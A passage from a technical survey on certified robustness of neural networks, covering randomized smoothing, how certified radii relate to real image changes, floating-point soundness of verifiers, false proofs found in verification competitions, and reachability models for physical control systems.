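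On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing approved 70% of images with 2,000 passes through the network for each. The quick check approved 56% with 51 passes, 50 to choose the label and one for the check. When the system ran the full certificate on every image the check rejected, it approved 72% with an average of 829 passes per image. The quick check falls further behind full smoothing at larger radii. At 0.5, it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for full smoothing.

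The saving comes with a much weaker guarantee. A tolerance of 5% allows 50,000 false approvals per million inputs, compared with 1,000 at the usual error rate for smoothing. Since the limit applies to all inputs and the check approves only 56% of them, up to 9% of the approvals could be false. These errors may also be concentrated in one class or group of users, and an attacker who can choose inputs may deliberately submit ones that are likely to be falsely approved.

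The calibration inputs must also come from the same source as the future unaltered inputs, and the engineer must recalibrate when that source changes. Even then, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. In one test without any perturbation, the measured rate was 5.8%. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

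## Checking whether a certified radius covers the changes that matter

A certified radius is just a number, such as 0.5. To know which real changes to an image or sensor reading it covers, a reader has to check how the certificate measures distance, whether the certified answer is right, and whether the radius suits the task. The same checks apply whether the radius comes from bounds on a network or from noisy copies of the input.

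### How the certificate measures distance

Suppose a change adds δ₁, …, δ_d to the d numbers that make up an input. The two usual measures of its size are

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) and ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|.

The smoothing theorem is stated in the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, as in the competition instances, where every colour value can change by up to 1/255.

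The square of the largest change is one term of the ℓ2 sum, so ‖δ‖∞ is never greater than ‖δ‖₂. If no number changes by more than t, the sum has d terms of at most t² each, so ‖δ‖₂ is at most √d·t. Together,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For inputs with d dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, while an ℓ∞ radius of r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r. Cullen and colleagues also give the conversion for other norms and warn that an attacker can get around a certificate in one norm by attacking in another.

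A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, so √d is about 388. If values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets every value change by 0.5/388, or about 0.0013. That is about a third of one grey level (1/255), the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by one full grey level is an ℓ2 change of 1.52, three times the radius, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the same radius lets every value change by 2.3 grey levels. Radii for images of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

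Ordinary changes in the weather or the camera's position are much larger in both norms. The table gives their sizes for a 224 × 224 image. The brightness and haze rows assume the image is uniformly mid-grey. The two brightness factors are the mildest settings in the driving tests of *RESBev* (2026).

| Change | ℓ∞, in grey levels | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by one grey level | 1 | 1.5 |
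| One black pixel turns white | 255 | 1.7 |
| Haze replaces a tenth of the light with white | 13 | 19 |
| A full-height edge between black and white moves by one pixel | 255 | 26 |
| Brightness × 0.85 | 19 | 29 |
| Brightness × 1.3 | 38 | 58 |

With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the largest ℓ2 radius that can be certified is 1.91, so the last four changes are far too large to be covered. Rotation is like the moving edge, because turning the image by one degree shifts points near its border by about two pixels. These changes matter in practice. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report in *TSS* that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

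### Whether the certified answer is right

Research papers usually test certificates on labelled images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for instance, defines the robustness radius as the distance to the nearest input that the model does not assign to the true class, so a misclassified image has a radius of zero. In deployment the true class is not available, so a certificate can give a misclassified image a positive radius.

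Cullen and colleagues argue against treating certificates as security because a certificate can mean something different once an image has been attacked. The nearest input with a different answer may be an attack if the image is clean, but if an attacker has already manipulated the image, that different answer may be the correct one. The certificate then measures how far the system is from getting it right. Their example is a randomised classifier that favours the same class with probability 0.75 at every input. At σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives it a radius of 0.34 everywhere. With ten equally common classes, it would be wrong nine times out of ten and still have a certificate for every wrong answer.

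Real classifiers can come close to this. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), a face-photograph classifier smoothed with ordinary noise at σ = 1 collapsed to answering "No-Smile", with a certified accuracy of 45%. Restricting the noise to directions in which real faces vary raised the certified accuracy to 86%.

The size of the certified radius does not show whether an image has been manipulated either. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced manipulated images that were misclassified but still received certificates. At σ = 0.5, their certified radii averaged 0.65 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.47 for natural images, and 0.38 on ImageNet, compared with 0.61 for natural images.

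Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate can help an attacker, since it shows where no successful attack exists and so narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They accept that any certificate helps, even if it does not provide complete security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other protections, resulting in "security theatre". To the objection that certificates are still a research tool for specialists who know their limits, they reply that people without this knowledge will also rely on certificates, especially as adoption grows.

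Their logical point is beyond dispute, but their prediction of complacency is a claim about human behaviour, and they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. Their argument is a good reason to describe certificates more carefully, but certificates are still useful because one around a correctly classified image rules out every attack within its radius.

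An engineer can use labelled data to measure how often certified answers are wrong. If 600 of 1,000 test images have a certificate of at least the required radius and the model misclassifies 30 of those, 5% of the certified answers are wrong. The engineer can't calculate that figure from certified accuracy alone, which is 57% here (570 of 1,000). The 5% applies only to similar, unmanipulated images.

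### When the radius is too small or too large

A radius of 0.5 on a large photograph is too small to rule out invisible attacks, as the example of a single grey level showed. But a radius can also be too large. Let ε*(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest input that people would put in a different class. If a classifier is right at x and its certified radius there is greater than ε*(x), the certificate proves that the classifier makes a mistake, because it gives that nearest input the same class as x.

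This had already happened by 2020 on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits and the only image task on which networks then resisted large changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change what people saw while staying within the certified distance. For each of 100 digits, their algorithm found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

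| Largest change to any pixel | Method | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under all changes up to 0.4. On the algorithm's images at 0.4, it returned the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of 0.4 could turn one digit into another.

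Training for robustness made this problem worse. When people relabelled the algorithm's images after changes of size 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time. A network that had resisted attacks of the same size on 60% of test images agreed only 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. It did not show up on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and tidy and include few of the in-between shapes that the changes produced.

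Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues later found the same problem at a radius that researchers had long treated as harmless, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The standard test on CIFAR-10 lets every colour value change by up to 8/255. They trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy under this attack, then examined the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong. They judged that 727 of them (7% of the whole test set) no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy under these attacks would be about 90%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the raters were three members of the research team, with GPT-4 as a fourth. Still, a few hundred such images are enough to show that perfect certified accuracy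 at 8/255 would be the wrong goal.

The problem also occurs with larger images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked people to sort images of 150,528 values into nine kinds of animal. They used a network trained to resist attacks to design changes with an ℓ2 size of 30. About 90% of people's answers then differed from the original category. When the changes were designed to make an image look like a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Random changes of the same size had no such effect, and neither did changes designed with an ordinary network. Anyone who chooses a radius by showing people random noise will therefore set it too high.

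Darkening a mid-grey image by 15% is a change of about 30 in ℓ2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and the change had an ℓ2 size of only 19, the same as adding a light haze. A classifier should ignore the haze and notice the pineapple, but any ℓ2 radius that covers one change also covers the other. They also prove that the norm has no easy replacement. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification task, because one could label any image by its nearest neighbour.

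### Certificates for rotation, lighting and other transformations

A more practical approach is to measure the transformation instead of the pixels. Rotating a photograph can change more than 100,000 values, but the rotation has only one parameter, the angle. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) apply random rotations or shifts to the copies and certify a range of angles or distances. If two successive rotations gave exactly the same image as one rotation by their combined angle, the smoothing formula would apply with σ in degrees. With σ = 10° and p_A = 0.9, the answer would then stay the same for any rotation of up to 12.8° in either direction.

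Rotations on a pixel grid do not add up exactly. A program computes each pixel of the rotated image by blending neighbouring pixels, so rotating by 5° and then by 10° gives a slightly different image from rotating by 15°. The certificate has to allow for this error. Fischer and colleagues bound it in three ways, which give a heuristic guarantee, a guarantee that holds for a known share of the data, and a guarantee that holds for the individual image.

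Li and colleagues deal with rotation by checking a fine grid of angles. They compute an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest grid angle. If the certified ℓ2 radius at every grid angle is larger than this bound, and the classifier gives the same answer at all of them, no angle in between can change the answer. This method gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° either way. A small ℓ2 radius is useful here because it only has to cover the difference between images at nearby angles.

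For lighting, Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, certify gamma correction, which raises every colour value to a power γ. Values of γ below 1 brighten the image and values above 1 darken it. Applying γ and then β gives the power γβ, so the parameters multiply instead of adding. With noise suited to this case, the answer is constant for γ between

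√(ln p_A / ln ½) and √(ln(1 − p_A) / ln ½).

For p_A = 0.9, this range runs from 0.39 to 1.82. At the bright end, a mid-grey value rises from 0.5 to 0.76, which on a 224 × 224 image is an ℓ2 distance of about 100. The certificate covers such a large distance because it applies only to this kind of change.

The range assumes that the program stores colour values without rounding. When Muravev and Petiushko gamma-corrected CIFAR-10 images with γ between 0.86 and 1.15 and rounded them to 256 levels, the rounding error had an ℓ2 size of up to 0.18 for 90% of images. They covered this error by adding ordinary pixel noise to each gamma-corrected copy. This multiplies the number of copies, and certified accuracy fell significantly. They also had to lower p_A by at least 0.11, mainly because the error bound fails for one image in ten, so an image needs a p_A above 0.61 instead of 0.5 to get any certificate.

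Other methods avoid random sampling. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) propagate bounds through the network for rotation and scaling. Their verifier is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, which makes it fast enough to use during training, and they applied it to a network for autonomous driving. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) examines combinations of rotation, scaling and shifts on large ImageNet networks. Each combination has only four parameters, one each for rotation, scaling, horizontal shift and vertical shift.

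Each of these certificates covers only the transformations it was computed for, within the stated ranges. A certificate for rotation does not cover fog, and separate certificates for rotation and brightness do not cover an image that is both rotated and dimmed. Rotating an image file is also not quite the same as tilting a camera, which brings new parts of the scene into view at the corners.

Some changes, such as snow or a different time of day, have no simple formula, so researchers describe them with an image generator or another learned model. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies classifiers against geometric and semantic changes made by a generator, and *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to specify the changes. These methods can certify against changes that no pixel norm describes well, but the proof covers only what the learned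 model can represent, which may not include a real snowy photograph.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, show how to measure this gap. They train a generator on pairs of images, each an original and a changed version. For new pairs, they look for the image closest to the changed one that the generator can produce within its permitted range. On real scenes photographed under 25 kinds of lighting, the average error was 0.006. If this is a mean squared difference per colour value, which is their example of a distance, the typical difference is about 20 grey levels. Because of this error, a certificate for the generated images would not by itself cover the real ones.

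### Choosing a radius from measured variation

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little unless you know the data, because a ball of that size might contain every other image in the dataset or none. Measuring the distance between classes is one way to supply this context. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Balls with a radius of half that distance around images from different classes do not overlap, so in principle a classifier could be correct everywhere in all of them. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, compare classifiers under random noise of this half-distance, 27/255.

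Half the distance between classes in a dataset is a poor choice for a certified radius. Siedel and colleagues acknowledge that it is not based on physical knowledge of the changes. It is also too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found changed labels at 8/255, and on MNIST, where the half-distance is 0.37, changes of 0.3 already altered what people saw. The half-distance overestimates the safe radius because the dataset lacks the images that lie between the classes.

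The earlier rule d ≤ τ < m gives a better starting point, with the certified radius as τ and the extra condition that the true class stays the same everywhere within that radius. An engineer can estimate d, the largest real change, by comparing pairs of readings of the same object under the conditions the system will meet. Suppose a manufacturer measures the tilt of 400 mounted cameras and the largest is 2.6°. If the next camera comes from the same process, the chance that its tilt exceeds 2.6° is at most 1 in 401. The manufacturer needs about 3,000 measurements to be 95% confident that the largest measured tilt exceeds that of 99.9% of all cameras.

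A rotation certificate of 5° would then more than cover the cameras, and people can easily read a road sign tilted by 5°. Rotation also has an upper limit, because half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. An engineer can find the limit for other changes by having people label examples deliberately designed to mislead them, since random examples make the limit look too high. If labels change at sizes below d, no radius in that measure can work, and the engineer needs a different measure.

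The measure matters for sensor noise. Suppose each colour value in a photograph has random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level. Two photographs of the same motionless scene then differ by about 2.15 in the ℓ2 norm, more than the limit of 1.91 at σ = 0.5. If nobody is choosing the noise, a worst-case certificate is unnecessary, and testing many pairs of photographs directly estimates how often the answer changes. Siedel and colleagues take this view of machine safety and regard deliberate attacks as mainly a security concern.

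When the set of changes is learned, the radius can be chosen using the pairs that trained the generator. Wong and Kolter record how far each observed CIFAR-10 corruption lies from the centre of the generator's range, and test at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those distances. A network trained against the worst changes in the set kept 72%, 66% and 56% accuracy when attacked at these radii, while an ordinary network kept 20%, 18% and 10%. The largest radius still leaves out a quarter of the observed corruptions, so a system that has to handle nearly all of them needs a radius at a higher percentile, and the accuracy at that radius is the one to report.

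## Checking that the proof holds for the program that runs

Nearly every proof described so far concerns a network or controller that computes with real numbers. A computer rounds, so the deployed program gives slightly different outputs from the network in the proof. The real-number network is therefore a slightly perturbed version of the program, and the proof carries over only if the margin is larger than the rounding error. The proof may also be wrong, because verifiers have bugs and rounding errors too.

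### Why the order of operations matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 53 in double precision and 24 in single precision. Double precision can represent 2⁵³ exactly, but 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 digits, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

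A neuron can add up thousands of products. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the order of addition can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs that the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can even vary from run to run, so the same input may not always give the same output.

### Soundness for the ideal network and for the deployed one

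Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is sound for the ideal network if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is sound for the deployed network if its bounds contain every output that the program can produce in the environment where it runs. Let R(x′) be the set of leads that the program can compute for the original class over its rivals at the input x′. The claim to prove is then

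for every x′ in the ball that the program can represent, and every z in R(x′), z ≥ 0.

Careful verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. This always gives valid bounds for the ideal network, but whether they hold for the program depends on whether the verifier follows the program's order of operations. Suppose the program adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ from left to right and outputs 0. A verifier that follows the same order encloses 2⁵³ + 1 between the neighbouring floating-point numbers 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, subtracts 2⁵³, and gets the interval [0, 2], which contains the program's output. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead rounds nothing and gets [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the program's output.

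Szász and colleagues prove that if the program always uses one known order, interval bounds computed in the same order and number format contain its output. They also prove that if the program may use any order, there are inputs and orders for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. A verifier could still get a valid lower bound by following the order that makes the program's output smallest, but sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Linear bounds and zonotopes do not solve the problem either, since for a sum of fixed numbers they work essentially like intervals.

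*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can make a verifier's robustness claims false. Five years later, none of the eight verifiers tested in another study was sound for the deployed network.

### Requiring a margin larger than the rounding error

For ordinary networks the errors are usually tiny. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. On three image classifiers running in single precision, a search found false certificates only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a second search found no certified test image with a differently classified image inside its radius. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the first search found false certificates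 at radii of up to 0.009.

This is reassuring for a network from a trusted source, but the certifier never checks how large the rounding errors are. Murray also shows that someone who controls the weights can get false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

The remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error and require a margin larger than that limit. Murray's certificate uses the winning class's lead over each other class. In real arithmetic, moving the input by at most ε changes the lead by at most L·ε, where L is the lead's Lipschitz constant. The deployed program has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The proof therefore goes by way of the real-number network:

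- At the input x, the exact lead is at least the computed lead minus E₁, a bound on the rounding error there.
- Moving from x to x′ reduces the exact lead by at most L·ε.
- At x′, the computed lead is at least the exact lead minus E₂, a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the ball.

The program's answer cannot change if

computed lead at x > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

Suppose the lead is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The ordinary check passes, because 2 is greater than Lε, which is 1.5. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.2, the stricter check also passes. If both are 0.3, the right-hand side of the stricter check is 2.1, so the certifier can't certify the program, even though it may be robust.

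Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. For a sum of n products, the error relative to the total of their absolute values is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, or roughly nu, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so the bound is about 0.00018 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network. The bound holds for every order of summation, which removes the difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified, at least for programs that follow the standard rules of rounding. In half precision u is 2⁻¹¹ and nu is 1.5, which is too large to be useful. The method must also prove that no intermediate number grows too large for the format.

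The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray's method certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to replace some of the worst-case assumptions.

| Task | Radius | Ignoring rounding | With rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
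| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The rounding bound grows with the size of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on handwritten characters. The network's size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10, since a network of the same design lost only 1.2 points on the characters. Accounting for rounding removed no certificates on any task in double precision, but in half precision the method certified nothing.

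How a tool allows for rounding greatly affects how many inputs it can prove robust. GPUPoly, an earlier verifier, adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis. In single-precision mode, it proved robustness for 90.5% of the MNIST test set, counting only images the network classified correctly, but for at most 0.02% on each of four other image tasks.

The certifier also has to allow for its own rounding errors, since a value of L that is slightly too low would invalidate the certificate. Exact fractions avoid these errors, but using them takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray does the heaviest part of the calculation in double precision with a proved limit on the error, which takes about 20 seconds for the whole network. After that, each certificate takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a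 proof, has confirmed the theory, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that issues the certificates. The theory also leaves out hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators, so engineers who use them cannot assume that the bound applies.

### How rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids part of this problem, but the noise it adds is still a difficulty. The method only counts the base classifier's outputs, so the counts already include the effects of any rounding inside the network, provided that the same program runs after deployment.

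The smoothing theorem relies on noisy copies of an image x overlapping heavily with noisy copies of a nearby image x′. In floating point, the computer rounds the sum of each colour value and its noise, and some results that are possible from x are impossible from x′. The effect is small for one colour value but accumulates over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) estimate that, for two images that differ by at most 2/255 in each value, the chance that a noisy copy of one is also a possible noisy copy of the other can be as low as two in ten million. A base classifier could then treat the two sets of copies quite differently, and the votes at x would provide almost no information about x′.

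Voráček and Hein demonstrate the failure with a classifier that has a single input. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, although the answer is different at a point 0.82 away. They found no comparable failure in the ordinary image classifiers they tested, but they warn that a dishonest company could use the flaw to obtain false certificates on a test set it already knows.

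They fix this by rounding every noisy colour value to a whole grey level before the network receives it. The noisy values then come from a finite list, and a program can compute the probability of each one as precisely as necessary. The procedure draws a random integer and looks up the corresponding grey level, instead of adding noise to the image in floating point. Nearby images now have the same possible noisy copies with slightly different probabilities, as the theorem requires. The radius in the example falls to 0.6, which is correct. The rounding step is part of the new base classifier, so the deployed system has to include it.

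The repair adds very little time if the procedure generates the noise once and reuses it for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the usual method, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.2% with both. Generating fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. Reusing noise does not raise the error rate for any single image, but one unlucky draw can produce false certificates for many images at once. The simple version of the repair works for inputs with a limited number of levels, such as image files, but sensor readings that can take any value need a more complex version.

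### False proofs from verifiers

Most verifiers in the annual competition do not control rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among those that assume real arithmetic for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its intervals outwards, but its developers promised this only for runs on CPUs, not GPUs, in the tool descriptions collected in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023).

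Some errors come from outside the verifier's own method. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported proving every instance in a set of Vision Transformers, a type of image classifier. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that these results were unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed the problems to a commercial optimiser, which could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, where counterexamples were expected. The competition had missed the error because its rules accept a "proved" result unless another tool finds a counterexample, and none had.

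Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test that does not depend on other tools. It contains 26 small networks and 206 instances with a counterexample that the researchers planted, so any "proved" result on those instances is wrong. They gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance and found false proofs from three:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten planted instances on two networks that average small windows of an image. When the tools split the inputs instead of the neurons, they still "proved" seven and four of them.
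- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of the 30 planted instances on two Vision Transformers and one network with smooth activation functions.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could process the Vision Transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library that assumed each window starts where the previous one ends, and it silently computed wrong bounds for any other spacing. The developers have since corrected it. The episode shows why agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Zhou and colleagues did not find the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the link to the optimiser. On most of the 26 networks no tool made a false claim, but a test like this can only reveal errors that its own instances happen to trigger.

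In 2025 the competition's organisers found for the first time that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the two rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, first requiring a clear violation on the organisers' computer and then also accepting a counterexample that missed a violation by no more than 0.000001. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the main track, including violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample.

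| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The second column can include correct proofs as well as false ones. A counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance is like a δ-sat answer, because the property may still hold exactly, by a margin of less than one millionth. In that case, a "proved" result would be correct for the ideal network, but rounding could easily make the property fail in the deployed program.

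The 2025 benchmarks also included two sets of problems with known answers: a version of SoundnessBench and 100 logic puzzles rewritten as networks, half of them solvable. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools against the known answers, which would catch a false proof even when no other tool finds the counterexample.

### Making the program's arithmetic predictable

Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier can be sound for deployment only under strong assumptions about the environment. The simplest assumption is that the program always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. Interval bounds that follow the same steps then cover its output, but the proof applies only to that configuration. A new processor, a library update or a different batch size can change the order and invalidate the proof. The engineer also has to avoid parallel routines whose order varies,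 which may slow the program down.

Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as no total is too large for the format. Jia and Rinard recommend networks with integer weights for this reason, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers and has a bounded rounding error. But converting a network's weights to integers produces a different network, which needs its own accuracy test and proof. Voráček and Hein also note that an existing integer-only method for smoothing does not cover some modern architectures, such as transformers, and that its certificates are only approximate because they rely on the formula for continuous noise.

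One can also verify the program's code directly, which leaves no gap between the code and the network in the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic setting, ESBMC solved 162 tasks without a wrong answer and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but gave wrong answers on 121. According to Murray, the largest network in these tests had 170,000 parameters, so this approach is currently realistic only for small controllers and classifiers.

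### Proofs that another program can check

An outsider can check a counterexample, but not a verifier's bare answer of "proved". Some verifiers therefore write a proof log, which records the steps of the proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check them.

A log proving that the small network from the discussion of branch and bound never outputs more than 0.6 would list the two branches, x at most 0.5 and x at least 0.5, and the calculation that bounds the output by 0.5 in each. The checker confirms that the branches cover every permitted x and that the arithmetic in each is correct. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the branches or computed its bounds, so a bug there can no longer produce a false proof that passes.

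A log for a real network may contain a very large number of branches, which the verifier needs time and storage to record. The checker should use exact fractions, or at least control its rounding. It also has to determine independently what each layer of the network does. A checker that took its description of the averaging windows from the faulty library would have accepted the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

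Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot check results from most other tools. Kaulen and colleagues write that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require a proof for every "proved" result. Even then, the proof would establish only the claim given to the verifier. If that claim describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, the engineer still needs a rounding bound or predictable arithmetic before applying the claim to the deployed program.

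## Checking that the model contains the physical system

A proof about the deployed program can establish which command it sends to the brakes. The vehicle's response then depends on its tyres, its load and the road, and no model predicts this response exactly. Engineers therefore add disturbances to the model until it allows everything that the real system does, and then prove the enlarged model safe.

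### The containment argument

The argument has two premises:

- Every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the enlarged model.
- No behaviour of the enlarged model is unsafe.

Therefore, no behaviour of the real system is unsafe. The earlier proof for braking between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s² has the same form, and it applies to any vehicle whose brakes stay within that range. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the argument to an autonomous vehicle, whose reachable set must not overlap that of the other traffic at any time step. This also requires a model of the other road users, and human behaviour is harder to bound than a motor's.

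A verifier can establish the second premise, but the first is a claim about the physical world, so it needs measurements. Accuracy on average is not enough to satisfy it. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that the usual ways of fitting a model minimise its average error without limiting its largest error.

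### How model error grows

Suppose the model's rate of change is wrong by at most η at every state that the real system visits. After a time t, the gap between model and system can be larger than ηt. Once they are in different states, they also move at different rates for that reason. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the model's rate of change, the gap grows at a rate of at most η plus L times the gap, so

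gap after time t ≤ (η/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

For η = 0.01 and L = 1 per second, the limit is 0.017 after one second and 1.47 after five. It reaches 1 after 4.6 seconds, and improving the model to make η ten times smaller only delays this to 6.9 seconds.

The formula is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every difference between two states drives them further apart. The system x′ = −x has L = 1, but its trajectories approach each other at a rate of 1 per second. The gap is at most η(1 − e^(−t)), which always stays below 0.01, whereas the first formula allows 1.47 after five seconds. Better bounds, such as the interval bound of Harapanahalli and colleagues, replace L with a rate c that is negative when trajectories converge. Their full bound also includes a disturbance term that levels off when c is negative.

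Only the model has to contract, so an engineer can compute c from its equations. The limit η is harder to get because it has to hold wherever the real system goes.

### Widening a reachable set by the gap

Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, use such a gap to extend a result from one controller to another. Their original controller is a safety filter, which changes a planned command only as much as needed to keep the system out of a forbidden region. Because the filter solves an optimisation problem at every instant, its reachable sets are slow to compute, so they train a neural network to imitate it.

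If the network's command and the original filter's never differ by more than M, and a unit change in the command alters the system's rate of change by at most ℓ, then ℓM replaces η. Ajeyemi and colleagues compute a box that contains every state the network-controlled system can reach, then move each side outwards by the gap. The wider box contains every state the system can reach with the original filter.

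In one test, a point moves around a circular obstacle of radius 1, with ℓ = 1 and M = 0.19. If trajectories converge at a rate of 1 per second, the gap stays below 0.19, and a side of the box running from 1 to 1.4 widens to at most 0.81 to 1.59. If they diverge at the same rate, the gap is 0.33 after one second and 3.6 after three, which is more than the width of the obstacle. Computing the boxes for 12 starting regions took about two seconds, and widening them took 0.02 seconds. The boxes showed which regions lead to the target and which lead to an unwanted resting point at the edge of the obstacle, where the system is safe but cannot reach the target.

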